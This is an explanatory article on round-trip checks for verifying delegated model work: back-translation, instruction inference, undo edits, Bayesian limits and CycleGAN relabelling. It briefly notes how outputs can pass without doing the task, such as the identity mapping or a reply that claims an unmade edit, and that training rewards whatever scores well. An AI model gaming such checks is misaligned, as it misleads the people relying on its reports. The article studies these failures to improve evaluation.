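# Round-trip consistency as a check on whether models did what was asked

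## What is a round-trip check?

A round-trip check tests a piece of work by trying to reverse it. A language model does something with a text, request or document, a model then tries to reconstruct the original from the result, and the user compares the two versions. For example, a user who reads no German can have an English sentence translated into German and back. If the same English sentence comes back, that is some evidence that the German is right.

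People want evidence of this sort because they now hand language models work that they can't easily check. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) points out that a person who delegates may lack the expertise or time to review the result. The usual way to grade a model is to compare its output with a reference, which is a correct answer written by a human. References are expensive. The paper's benchmark covers 52 professional domains, including crystallography and music notation, and each would need its own experts to write them. Ordinary users have no reference, because someone who already had a correct translation wouldn't ask for one. A round-trip check is *reference-free*, meaning that it needs only the original, which the user already has.

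The *forward step* is the operation the user cares about, such as translating, answering or editing. The *return step* is meant to reverse it, and the two together make one *round trip*. A *similarity measure* scores how closely the returned item matches the original, usually from 0 to 1. The *reconstruction score* is the value of that measure after one or more round trips.

Language models give different outputs on different tries, so a single round trip is a noisy measurement. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, therefore define the score as an average. Write x for the original, y for an output of the forward step, and x′ for what the return step makes of y. Then

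score(x) = the average of sim(x, x′), over many samples of y from x and of x′ from y.

The experiments on computer code used three forward outputs and one return for each. With an all-or-nothing similarity measure, if two of the three trips restore the original, the score is 2/3. One model can do both steps with different prompts, or two models can each do one.

Sometimes the return step would succeed whatever description the forward step supplied, for example because a missing line of code is obvious from the lines around it. So Allamanis and colleagues also run the return step on an uninformative placeholder ("TODO: Implement.") and subtract that score from the score with the real description. The difference, called the *forward lift*, measures how much the forward output helped.

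### One request, three checks

Suppose a project manager writes, "Move the deadline from 3 May to 10 May." That request can make a round trip in three different ways.

*Back-translation* means translating the manager's sentence into another language and then back. A colleague in Berlin needs it in German, so the forward step produces "Verschiebe die Frist vom 3. Mai auf den 10. Mai." The return step receives only the German and produces English, perhaps "Postpone the deadline from 3 May to 10 May." The manager then compares the two English sentences. If the German had put the new deadline in March, the new English sentence would probably have had March in it too. One of the two languages can also be a programming language. Allamanis and colleagues had models describe a piece of code in plain English and then rewrite the code from the description. They compared the two versions by running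 unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as intended.

*Instruction inference* starts from the model's answer. The manager sends the request to an assistant, and the assistant replies, "Done. The deadline was 3 May and is now 10 May." A model then sees only that reply and guesses what the request was, "Change the deadline from 3 May to 10 May." The check compares the guessed request with the real one and does not grade the reply directly. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) builds a method called FLIP on this idea. It rests on the assumption that a good answer, if it is long and specific enough, contains enough information to recover the request. A bare "Done." would be a good reply to the manager, but the request could not be recovered from it. A more serious problem is that the longer reply scores well even if the assistant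 never changed the project plan.

The *undo check* has a model edit the project plan and then reverse the edit. In the forward step, the model applies the manager's instruction and returns an edited plan. In a separate session, with no record of the first, a model receives the edited plan and the inverse instruction: "Move the deadline from 10 May to 3 May." The check compares the whole original plan with the whole restored plan, so a missing budget line lowers the score even though neither instruction mentioned the budget. Laban and colleagues use much harder edits. In one, the model splits a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by expense category, then merges them back into a single file in date order. Each round trip should return the document to its original state, so another can start from the result. A series of round trips on the same document is called a *relay*, and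 theirs were ten round trips long.

All three checks depend heavily on the similarity measure, which can penalize a harmless synonym as much as a wrong date. Wang and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines the share of the guess's words that occur in the request with the share of the request's words that occur in the guess. The manager's request has nine words. The guess "Change the deadline from 3 May to 10 May" matches eight of them and scores 8/9, or about 0.89. The guess "Move the deadline from 3 May to 17 May" has the wrong date, but it also matches eight words and gets the same score.

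To avoid this, Laban and colleagues wrote a separate parser and scoring rule for each of their 52 domains. Their recipe scorer gives 40% of the weight to ingredients, 40% to steps and 20% to tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. This kind of measure is clearly better when one exists, but someone has to build it, and a document with no regular structure is hard to parse.

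### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists used round-trip checks with human translators long before anyone used them with language models. The standard citation is *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970), a study in which 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam, with ten languages between them, translated or back-translated six essays. The practical aim was to produce questionnaires that would mean the same thing in different countries. *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires* (Coulthard, 2013) describes the procedure in detail: one bilingual translates the questionnaire, another translates it back without having read the original, and the researcher compares the two versions in the source language. Brislin wrote only that identical versions "suggest" that the translation in the middle is equivalent, and he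 listed several ways in which a match could mislead.

Brislin acknowledged that others had used back-translation before him. One of his examples was a 1963 survey in Laos by a researcher named Fink, who couldn't find anyone competent to translate English into Lao. Fink had the questions translated from English to Thai to Lao, then back through Thai to English, and revised the English questions where the versions differed. Back-translation has since become nearly compulsory for health questionnaires, though Coulthard, a medical translator, argues that expert translators make it unnecessary.

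Free online machine translation made round-trip checks available to the general public. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, describes users who don't know the target language translating a text into it and back with the same system to see how good the system is. He quotes an earlier researcher who called this the "seemingly most natural way" to evaluate a translation but immediately warned against it. Somers tested the method and found it a poor guide for the systems of the time, whereas Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, reached the opposite conclusion for modern neural systems.

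The other source of the idea is software testing. In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. Liu (2023), in *Exploring Round-trip Properties in Property-based Testing*, describes round-trip properties as a particularly useful kind of rule. They require that running a function, then another that undoes it, returns the original input. For example, decompressing a compressed file must restore the file. *The Encode/Decode invariant*, a tutorial for the Python testing library Hypothesis, gives a small example. Run-length encoding stores a string as characters and counts, so "110" becomes two 1s and one 0. Without the line of code that resets the counter when the character changes, "110" comes back as "1100". The tool finds that input by itself, and the programmer doesn't have to write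 down the correct encoding.

Allamanis and colleagues took their inspiration directly from this practice. But a decompressor gives the same output every time, and exact equality is the right standard for files. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the results have to be averaged. A good paraphrase also differs from the original, so the check needs a measure of similarity, which is difficult to get right.

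### Asking again, and asking a judge

Self-consistency is another reference-free method that is easy to confuse with a round trip. It involves asking the model the same question many times and trusting the answer it gives most often. This compares the model's outputs with each other, whereas a round trip compares an output with something the user supplied.

To see why that matters, suppose the manager had written "from 3/5 to 10/5", and the model reads dates the American way. Ask it for a German translation ten times and it may produce the same sentence ten times, with March and October in it. Agreement is perfect and the translation is wrong. Send the German back, and the English is likely to mention March 5 and October 5, which the manager will notice. (Unless the return step also writes its dates in American numerals. Then "3/5" and "10/5" come back intact, and the two mistakes have cancelled.)

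Models are often consistently wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 graduate-course participants put each question to a model 50 times. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered graduate-level multiple-choice questions from the GPQA Diamond set. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on several variants of finance questions, for instance with the wording changed or the options reordered. Of all the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across variants. Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right, since the odds of error were about eight times higher among the inconsistent answers, but it can't reveal errors that a model makes every time.

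The other method is a *judge model*, a language model that receives both the request and the answer and rates the answer, say from 1 to 10. In instruction inference, the return step never receives the request, so it can't approve an answer just because it looks relevant. It has to generate text instead, and Wang and colleagues found that small models were better at this than at judging. Judges also have a more basic limit. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on business and finance questions in which judges without a reference answer agreed with human experts mainly on questions the judges could have answered themselves.

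The two methods can overlap, because a judge model can also serve as the similarity measure inside a round trip. Laban and colleagues tested this by asking GPT 5.4 to rate how equivalent two documents were. On pairs of similar length, where no large missing section makes the difference obvious, its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with their parser-based scores.

Judge ratings and round-trip scores are also useful for training. In *reinforcement learning*, each of the model's outputs gets a *reward*, a number that scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. A flaw in the score that hardly matters for measurement can matter a lot in training, because the model learns to produce whatever scores well.

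### Three things a user may want

"Did the model do what I asked?" combines three questions: whether it attempted the task, whether it did the task correctly, and whether it left everything else alone. Suppose the project plan mentions the deadline twice, once in the heading and once in the text. Here is how the undo check would probably treat some possible edits.

| What the forward step does | Attempted? | Correct? | Rest unchanged? | Undo check |
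|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes both dates to 10 May | Yes | Yes | Yes | Original returns |
| Changes both dates and drops a budget line | Yes | Yes | No | Budget line stays missing |
| Changes only the heading | Partly | No | Yes | Original returns |
| Changes both dates to 17 May | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on whether the return step resets a date that doesn't match its instruction |
| Returns the plan untouched | No | No | Yes | Original returns |

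The untouched plan gets a perfect score because it has no 10 May deadline for the inverse instruction to move, so it stays as it was. A *degenerate solution* is behaviour that scores well on the round trip without performing the task. This one, returning the input unchanged or copying it into the output, is called the *identity mapping*. The software version has the same flaw. Encoding and then decoding should return the original input, and two functions that each return their input unchanged satisfy that rule.

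Laban and colleagues interpret their score as a measure of "content preservation through editing cycles", not of the quality of any single edit. To check whether models attempted the edits at all, they separately had a judge model review the instruction and the documents before and after each step, without considering whether the attempt was correct. They had found attempts easier to judge than correctness.

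Instruction inference mostly tests whether the answer addresses the request. An off-topic answer leads to the wrong guess about the instruction, but a false answer to the right question may still lead to the right guess. A newly written answer usually has no existing text to preserve. In translation, correctness and preservation are nearly the same, because the task is to change the words while keeping the meaning. That is probably why round-trip checks seemed so natural there. An edit, however, is supposed to change the document's meaning somewhere, and an undo check compares the two versions only after the return step has tried to reverse that change.

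## What does it prove when the original comes back intact?

A round-trip check shows whether the original came back, but the user wants to know whether the forward step was right. Either can be true without the other, so there are four cases.

In the best case, the forward step is correct, the backward step recovers the original, and the similarity score is high.

Sometimes the forward step is right and the original doesn't come back. In Somers's example from machine translation, "Select this link to look at our home page" became serviceable Italian, which then became "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." Only the return step had failed, but a user who read no Italian would have thrown away a usable translation. A similarity measure that penalizes paraphrase also makes a correct forward step look wrong. So does any task that is supposed to lose information, since nobody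 can expand a good one-page summary back into the original ten pages.

When the forward step is wrong and the original doesn't come back, the check has worked. But the user can't distinguish this from the Italian example, because a low score doesn't show which step went wrong. Laban and colleagues call this problem "round-trip opacity."

The dangerous case is a wrong forward step followed by a perfect return. Another of Somers's examples is "Tit for tat", which became "Melharuco para o tat" in Portuguese. The system had taken "tit" for the bird and left "tat" in English, so the Portuguese is meaningless, but it came back as "Tit for tat". *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* attributes the difference between its favourable results and Somers's findings to this kind of copying, which statistical translation systems did and neural ones do not.

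How much a pass proves depends mainly on how often wrong work passes.

### Tracing an error through both steps

Suppose the forward step produces a wrong output, y, from the original, x. The return step then turns y into some x′. The user notices the mistake only if x′ differs from x and the difference lowers the similarity score. In an appendix on the assumptions behind their undo checks, Laban and colleagues list most of the ways this check can fail.

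To begin with, the forward step has to change something, or the identity mapping passes. Laban and colleagues also rule out edits that only add material. Suppose the instruction is to append a summary to a report. The inverse instruction is to delete the summary, and the report comes back intact whether the summary was excellent or nonsense. Half-finished edits are a milder version of the same problem, because a smaller change is easier to reverse. (A judge model put about one in six of the steps they sampled in that category.)

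The return step also has to preserve the mistake. Laban and colleagues want it to be approximately *injective*, meaning that different inputs lead to different outputs. Strict injectivity is too much to ask, because German has a familiar and a polite way to write "Move the deadline", and both should lead back to the same English. But a wrong output shouldn't lead back to the same text as a right one. A capable language model may break this rule by correcting errors, so a better return step could make the check worse. For example, if a recipe's translation mistakenly calls for 200 kg of butter, a model translating it back might well write 200 g, because that is a normal amount, and the check would miss the error.

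In the extreme case, the return step can reproduce the original whatever it receives. The forward lift is meant to expose this, but Allamanis and colleagues point out that a lift near zero is ambiguous. The forward output may have been uninformative, or the original may have been so predictable that no output could have helped. Either way, a pass is weak evidence that the forward step was any good.

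Errors in the two steps can also cancel. One of the edits that Laban and colleagues wrote for an accounting ledger converts the amounts to euros. Suppose the instruction doesn't specify the exchange rate, and the model uses 0.80 euros to the dollar when the right rate is 0.90. A $100 expense becomes €80 instead of €90. If the return step uses the right rate, €80 becomes $88.89 and the user notices the error, but if it uses 0.80 again, the user gets back the original $100.

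Laban and colleagues consider it negligibly unlikely that two errors will cancel out, because language models are random and don't make systematically opposite errors. That seems right for slips such as a miscopied digit, but it is much less convincing for a wrong exchange rate, which the same model will probably apply in both directions. Using two different models would help, but Allamanis and colleagues avoided this because a good programming model would get a low score whenever the other model wrote poor descriptions.

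Each edit must also have exactly one correct inverse. Laban and colleagues exclude instructions like "make this recipe more appealing" because no inverse instruction reliably restores the old recipe. Reordering the sections of a document causes a similar problem, since the new order doesn't show what the old one was. They get around this by having the model record the original order in a separate file. This probably weakens the check, because the return step can use that file to put the sections back correctly however badly the forward step arranged them.

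Even if a mistake is still present in the final document, the similarity measure has to detect it. If the parser for a ledger ignores comments, a model can delete every comment without lowering its score. Laban and colleagues tested their parsers by removing blocks of content and confirming that the score fell in proportion. They acknowledge that errors in anything a parser doesn't capture will go undetected.

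### A misfiled expense

A round-trip check can pass even when the model makes a mistake in the first step. Suppose the model has to split a ledger into files by expense category, then merge them by date. To split the ledger correctly, it has to work out what each expense was for. But if it puts a $48 train ticket under office supplies instead of travel, the merge still returns the ticket to its original place, because the date order doesn't depend on which file an expense came from. The merged ledger matches the original, so the check misses the error.

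This is an inference from the definition of the edit, and Laban and colleagues don't report observing it. It doesn't depend on which model is used. With ten expenses and four categories, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to file the expenses, and all of them merge into the same ledger. If each expense has one proper category, only one of those filings is right. A model that filed expenses at random would still get full marks, provided it copied each one accurately.

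The check does catch other mistakes. A dropped expense stays missing, a duplicate turns up twice, and a wrong amount stays wrong. It would even catch the train ticket if the model had changed the category name in the entry itself, since the wrong name would still be there after the merge. But it can't test the sorting, which was the part that needed judgment.

A correct split could also fail. If two expenses have the same date, date order doesn't determine which comes first, so a scorer that penalizes differences in order could mark down a correct split.

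A round trip tests only the parts of the forward step's work that the return step has to use. Converting euros back to dollars uses every amount, so any wrong amount comes back wrong. Merging the expenses by date doesn't use their categories, so it doesn't reveal that the train ticket was misfiled. If the original ledger had grouped expenses by category, the return step would have needed the categories, and the ticket would have come back in the wrong group.

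### How much should a pass raise confidence?

Suppose that 80% of a model's outputs are right, that right outputs pass the check 90% of the time, and that wrong ones pass 30% of the time. These are made-up numbers, but they make the arithmetic easy. Out of 100 outputs:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Of the 78 outputs that pass, 72 are right, so a pass raises the user's confidence from 80% to 92%. Of the 22 that fail, 8 are right, so a failure lowers it to 36%. A failure is therefore a good reason to check the output again, but not to discard it.

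Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds. Before the check, the odds that an output is right are 4 to 1. A pass multiplies them by the pass rate for right outputs divided by the pass rate for wrong ones. Here that is 90/30, or 3, so the odds become 12 to 1.

Now suppose that wrong outputs also pass 90% of the time, as they might if most of the errors were misfiled expenses. Then 72 right outputs and 18 wrong ones pass, so 80% of the passing outputs are right, the same share as before the check. Yet the overall pass rate has risen from 78% to 90%, which anyone looking only at the scores would take as an improvement. To tell a good model from a useless check, the user needs to know how often wrong outputs pass, and measuring that requires some outputs already known to be wrong.

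What a pass proves also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If only 20 of 100 outputs are right, and the pass rates are again 90% and 30%, then 18 right outputs and 24 wrong ones pass. A pass now raises the chance that an output is right to just 43%. The check was quite reassuring for a strong model, but a weak model's output is still more likely to be wrong than right after passing it.

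Repeating the check helps only with wrong outputs that pass by luck. If the results are independent, three passes multiply the odds that the output is right by 27, raising them from 4 to 1 to 108 to 1, or better than 99%. But the train ticket in the wrong file passes every time, so repeated passes provide no more evidence than the first.

### What the information-theory bound guarantees

Information theory gives a more flattering account of what a good reconstruction proves, and the account is correct as far as it goes.

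*Entropy*, written H(X), measures uncertainty about X. If a manager is equally likely to send any of four instructions, the entropy is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which one it was. *Mutual information*, I(X;Y), measures how much of that uncertainty disappears, on average, once someone has seen the model's output, Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the output. If the output always identifies the instruction, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is the full 2 bits. If the output is always "Done.", the mutual information is zero.

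Calculating this directly takes p(x|y), the true probability of each instruction given each output, and usually nobody knows it. But a return step supplies an estimate. Let q(x|y) be the probability that the return step assigns to instruction x after receiving output y. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, review a bound that Barber and Agakov derived in 2003:

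I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(x|y)]

E[…] means the average over instructions and the outputs they lead to, and logarithms are to base 2. By definition, H(X|Y) is −E[log p(x|y)], so the two sides are equal when q is the true p. Replacing p with an estimate q lowers the average by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. This divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is never negative, so no estimate predicts the instructions better, on average, than the true probabilities do.

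The term containing q is a reconstruction score. It is zero when the return step is always certain and right, and it becomes more negative as the return step does worse. If the return step always gives 90% probability to the true instruction, the term is log 0.9, or about −0.15, and the output must carry at least 1.85 bits. If the return step gives each of the four instructions 25%, the term is −2 and the bound is zero. *ALICE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) proves the same inequality in another form, with reconstruction loss as an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty.

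So a good reconstruction proves that the output contains information about the original. A bad one doesn't prove that the information is missing, since q may be at fault, as it was with the serviceable Italian. In practice, H(X) is usually unknown for realistic requests, although Poole and colleagues note that we can still compare how much information two outputs carry about the same X. Everyday similarity measures such as word overlap aren't log probabilities, so the bound applies to them only loosely.

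The bigger problem is that an output can contain full information about a request without complying with it. Mutual information doesn't change if someone relabels the outputs, as long as different outputs keep different labels. Suppose the manager's four instructions are to move the deadline, add a budget line, rename the project and delete a task, and the model can make any of these four edits. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign a different edit to each instruction. In all 24, the edit identifies the instruction, so mutual information reaches its 2-bit maximum. Only one of the 24 does what the manager asked, and in nine of them every instruction leads to the wrong edit.

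A scrambled model like this would pass an actual round trip only if the return step used the same code. An ordinary language model that receives a plan with a new budget line will output a request for a budget line, so the check will correctly fail. The 2-bit maximum assumes the best possible return step, which would use the code. Relabelling is therefore mostly a danger when the two steps have adapted to each other, for instance because someone trained them together. The same problem occurs on a small scale when a currency conversion uses the wrong exchange rate in both directions.

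### The same problem in image translation

Researchers have worked out the relabelling problem formally for images. CycleGAN, a method from 2017, learns to turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras without matched pairs. It trains one network for each direction. The outputs, as a collection, must look like real pictures of the target kind, and a round trip must restore each picture. Neither requirement specifies which zebra goes with which horse.

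Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, discuss a similar system that maps handbags to shoes in a matching style. They ask why it doesn't turn striped bags into checkerboard shoes and checkerboard bags into striped ones. Realistic shoes would still come out, and each bag would still come back. To put it generally, let h be the forward map, h′ the return map and Π any reversible shuffling of the outputs. Shuffle after the forward step and unshuffle before the return step, and the round trip becomes

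(h′ ∘ Π⁻¹) ∘ (Π ∘ h) = h′ ∘ h

where ∘ means that the map on its right goes first. The shuffle cancels, so the reconstruction is exactly as good as before. If Π only exchanges items that are equally common, the outputs as a collection also look as realistic as before.

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved that any shuffle that preserves the probabilities turns one perfect solution into another, and that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such shuffle. There are therefore as many perfect solutions as there are such shuffles. A second solution exists whenever two items are equally likely or the data vary continuously, as real pictures do in features such as lighting and object size. For four equally likely instructions, there are again 24 solutions.

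They also showed that a network can find these unwanted solutions. They trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits, where the obvious solution is to leave every digit unchanged. The network tended to permute the digits instead, for example by exchanging 2s and 6s.

### What makes the right mapping unique

Identifying the right mapping takes evidence beyond the round trip. In simple cases, unequal frequencies can provide it. Suppose managers send the four instructions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. A model that follows instructions will make each edit as often as managers ask for it, which no scrambled assignment will do. But the user has to check these proportions as well as the round trips, and the method fails if two instructions are equally common.

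Galanti and colleagues hypothesize that the intended mapping is the simplest one, meaning the one that needs the fewest network layers, because exchanging stripes and checks takes extra layers. When they turned photographs of men into photographs of women and vice versa, a six-layer network kept the output closest to the input. Deeper networks made convincing faces that no longer corresponded to the originals. In several tasks they got well-matched results without the round-trip requirement, which suggests that simplicity accounted for much of the match.

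Even so, requiring the simplest mapping can leave more than one candidate. In their toy example, which maps one line segment onto another, the smallest workable network has two solutions, one the mirror image of the other. Their theorem limits the number of simplest mappings but doesn't reduce it to one, and it depends on an assumption about deep networks that they call an open question.

Another remedy is to penalize the network for changing pictures that already belong to the target set. Moriakov and colleagues found that this reduces the ambiguity but doesn't eliminate it, and it makes little sense when the two sets look very different. They advise against using CycleGAN in critical tasks such as medical imaging when the two sets differ substantially.

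Labels are more effective. In *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, Shrestha and Fu (2024) match several subgroups separately. If the bags and shoes were all labeled as striped or checkerboard, the network could no longer swap the patterns undetected. According to *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025), two groups can be enough if they are suitably diverse. The drawback is that every item needs a label.

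The other option is to supply a few correctly matched pairs. Li and colleagues show why they are needed with an example that has two symbols on each side. Both one-to-one mappings reconstruct the original perfectly, and only paired examples can show which one is correct. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) prove that a single pair can be enough under two further conditions. The outputs as a collection have to match the target distribution. The true mapping also has to be *sparse*, meaning that each input feature affects only some of the output features, in a pattern that distinguishes it from every other input feature.

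Their proof rules out wrong mappings in stages. Looking for the sparsest mapping leaves only those that reorder features or distort them one at a time. Matching the distribution leaves a finite number of these. One randomly chosen correct pair then rules out all the wrong ones with probability one. In practice, they find that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results for 128 by 128 pixel images.

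The manager's four instructions have no such structure, so they need more pairs. One verified pair of instruction and edit leaves 6 of the 24 mappings, two pairs leave 2, and three leave only 1. A language model has in effect already been given many such pairs, because its training text is full of requests followed by answers and sentences with their translations. That is probably why an ordinary model doesn't treat "move the deadline" as a request for a budget line.

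Even with paired examples, the round trip wouldn't catch the misfiled train ticket. Merging by date discards the categories, so someone has to open the travel file and check.

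## Does round-trip translation track translation quality?

Back-translating a health questionnaire is meant to catch translation mistakes before patients answer it. For example, a question about chest pain might come back as one about heartache.

Brislin gave three reasons why a match could mislead. The two translators may share a rule for translating words that aren't really equivalent, such as "friend" and "amigo". The second translator may make sense of a badly written translation and translate it back into good prose. Or the first translator may keep the grammar of the original, which makes the text easy to translate back but strange to anyone who speaks only the target language.

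Word-for-word translation of an idiom causes the same trouble. "Es regnet Katzen und Hunde", the literal German for "It's raining cats and dogs", is not how Germans describe heavy rain, but translating it back literally gives the exact English idiom. A good translation, "Es regnet in Strömen" ("it's raining in streams"), will probably come back as something like "It's pouring", which matches the original less closely even though the translation is better.

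The alternative in health research is to have a committee of experts compare the translation with the original. Epstein and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire*, tested both methods by making four French versions of an English questionnaire, one with each method, one with both and one with neither. Bilingual assessors preferred the versions reviewed by a committee, and back-translation added little. The study covered one questionnaire in one well-served language pair, and competent translators had probably left few gross errors for back-translation to find. Early machine translation made many gross errors, so back-translation might have been more useful there.

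### Somers's two experiments

Somers asked two questions that a website owner might have had in 2005: which free online translator is best, and how well will it translate my text? To answer the first, he used five systems to translate four texts of about 100 sentences each into another language and back. Two texts from tourist-office websites and one from European Parliament proceedings went from French into English and back. The fourth, also from the Parliament, went from English into German and back.

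He scored each forward translation against a human reference and each round trip against the original. His main measure was BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that two texts share. Across the 20 combinations of text and system, the correlation between the two scores was −0.04, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The scores would rise and fall together if the round trip were a good guide to the quality of the forward translation. For two of the texts, the system with the best forward translation came fourth or fifth out of five on the round trip.

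The round trip often scored higher than the forward translation, and the gap was widest when the forward translation was poor. Somers attributes this to systems translating word by word when they couldn't analyze a sentence, so that much the same words came back. One sentence about the Russian courts became ungrammatical German and returned as English beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us". It still contained about two-thirds of the original words, which was enough for a BLEU score of 0.59.

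For the second question, Somers compared three of the hard texts with three easy ones: Goldilocks, some Canadian weather forecasts and a tourist phrase book. The easy texts got better forward translations, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six, and the correlation between forward and round-trip scores was −0.31. He concluded that round-trip translation was useless.

That claim was too strong, because with six texts, or even 20 combinations of text and system, chance could have had a large effect on the results. A second word-matching measure, the F-score, gave correlations of 0.61 and 0.59 on the same translations, which Somers dismissed as still too low to be useful. He also acknowledged that nobody had rated the translations for intelligibility. He had shown only that, for the systems of 2005, a high BLEU score on the round trip did not indicate a high BLEU score on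 the forward translation.

### Was copying to blame?

*Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* attributes the mismatch between round-trip and forward scores in statistical translation systems mainly to copying. These systems relied on a table of phrases and their translations, and they usually left a word in the original language if it wasn't in the table. An English word left in a German sentence lowers the forward score, but it stays the same when the sentence is translated back into English, which raises the round-trip score.

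To test this, the paper's experiments used statistical systems that translated English to and from German, Czech and French. Each system ran once with unknown words copied and once with them dropped. The correlation between forward and round-trip BLEU scores was between −0.90 and −1.00 for every language pair with copying, and 0.99 or 1.00 without it.

The setup probably exaggerates this reversal. The competing systems were all built with the same software and differed in how much of the phrase table they kept. A smaller table means more unknown words, so these systems differed mainly in how many words they had to copy or drop. Somers compared different products, which presumably differed in many other ways.

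The two scores also ranked the systems less similarly than those correlations suggest. Kendall's τ, which compares only the rankings, ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 without copying. At 0.20, the two scores agreed on which system was better in only 60% of pairs.

The similarity measure may have been as much of a problem as copying. *Revisiting Round-trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) points out that BLEU penalizes a round trip for returning a paraphrase. The paper instead compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The resulting scores worked consistently for statistical and neural systems, and they matched human judgments better than any of the reference-free methods entered in a 2019 competition. If copying had been the whole problem, the scores should still have worked poorly for statistical systems. Somers's jump from −0.04 to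 0.61 when only the measure changed also suggests that the measure mattered a lot.

### Ranking whole systems

Neural systems copy less from the original than statistical systems do. In tests between German and English, about 9% of the words in a neural system's translation matched words in the original, compared with 17% to 21% for a statistical system. Most of the neural system's matches were proper names, which shouldn't change in translation.

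*Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* compares round-trip and forward BLEU scores for mBART50, a neural system that handles 50 languages. Across 380 combinations of source and target language, the correlation between the two scores was 0.78 when the round trip started in the source language and 0.94 when it started in the target language.

The second kind of round trip starts with text in the target language. To test an English-to-German system, we translate German text into English, use the system to translate it back into German, and compare the result with the original. Because the system does the last step, bad German shows up directly. This test requires German text but no reference translations. It's a good way to rate a system, but it can't help someone who wants to check the German version of one particular English sentence.

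Much of both correlations probably comes from some languages being harder than others. Any system will do better on a well-documented language than on an obscure one, whether we score the forward translation or the round trip. A more demanding test is to rank several systems on the same two languages. The paper does this for five systems on news articles, in ten translation directions, using a formula fitted beforehand to predict forward scores from round-trip scores. When the round trip started from the source language, the average correlation was only 0.58, and the predictions put 74% of pairs of systems in the right order. When it started from the target language, the correlation was 0.86 and 85% of pairs were in the right order.

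On biomedical texts, the average correlation fell to 0.47 even for trips that started in the target language, and for English to Chinese it was about zero. The paper suggests this is because the formula was fitted to single sentences, while the biomedical scores were for whole documents. All these tests took the "right" order of the systems from automatic scores against a reference, so they don't directly show that people would have ranked the systems the same way.

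Copying can still distort a ranking. When the researchers added two copying statistical systems to a group of three to five neural ones, the correlation between predicted and actual scores fell to between −0.30 and −0.40. They then had every system translate every other system's output back, and averaged the results. This raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.98 and identified the copying systems every time. Part of the improvement comes from the copying systems being much worse than the rest. Among the neural systems alone, the same method gave a correlation between 0.43 and 0.81. Questionnaire researchers similarly have a different translator do the back-translation.

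### Two benchmarks from 2026

Round-trip translation is again popular for testing language models in languages with few reference translations or competent judges. If a text is translated from English into Fijian and back, for example, the judge only has to compare two English texts. But the test still depends on a model that can translate Fijian back into English.

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) introduce a benchmark called Lost in Translation (LiT) in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*. It sends 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages, such as Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and back to English. A single judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast, deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passes if it scores at least 80.

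The best of the 22 language model configurations tested, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, passed 97% of the time on chains of well-resourced languages and 59% of the time on the African and South American chains. The runner-up on those two chains passed 32% of the time.

Their main evidence that such scores are meaningful is a rank correlation of 0.94 with LMArena, a site where users compare the answers of different models. The comparison covers three models, each with and without extended reasoning. With six entries, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only by one swap of neighbors. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders match at least that well, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

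It's less clear what the correlation validates. Skorobogat and colleagues computed it from simple round trips through one language at a time, in seven major languages including French and Chinese, so it doesn't show whether the chains work or whether the scores for Swahili and Quechua can be trusted. LMArena users also rate answers in general rather than translations.

To address the old objections to round trips, Skorobogat and colleagues tested the models on another 60 texts full of idioms, ambiguous words and changes of tone. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the main benchmark. But the researchers scored both sets by round trip, so a weakness that all round trips share would affect both and leave the order unchanged.

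Their inspection of individual translations is more informative. When an intermediate translation was awkward, the stronger models often carried the awkwardness back into English instead of fixing it. This eases Brislin's second worry, that a translator will repair mistakes on the way back. But faithful back-translation doesn't expose a translation that is too literal, because the most faithful English version of "Es regnet Katzen und Hunde" is "It's raining cats and dogs".

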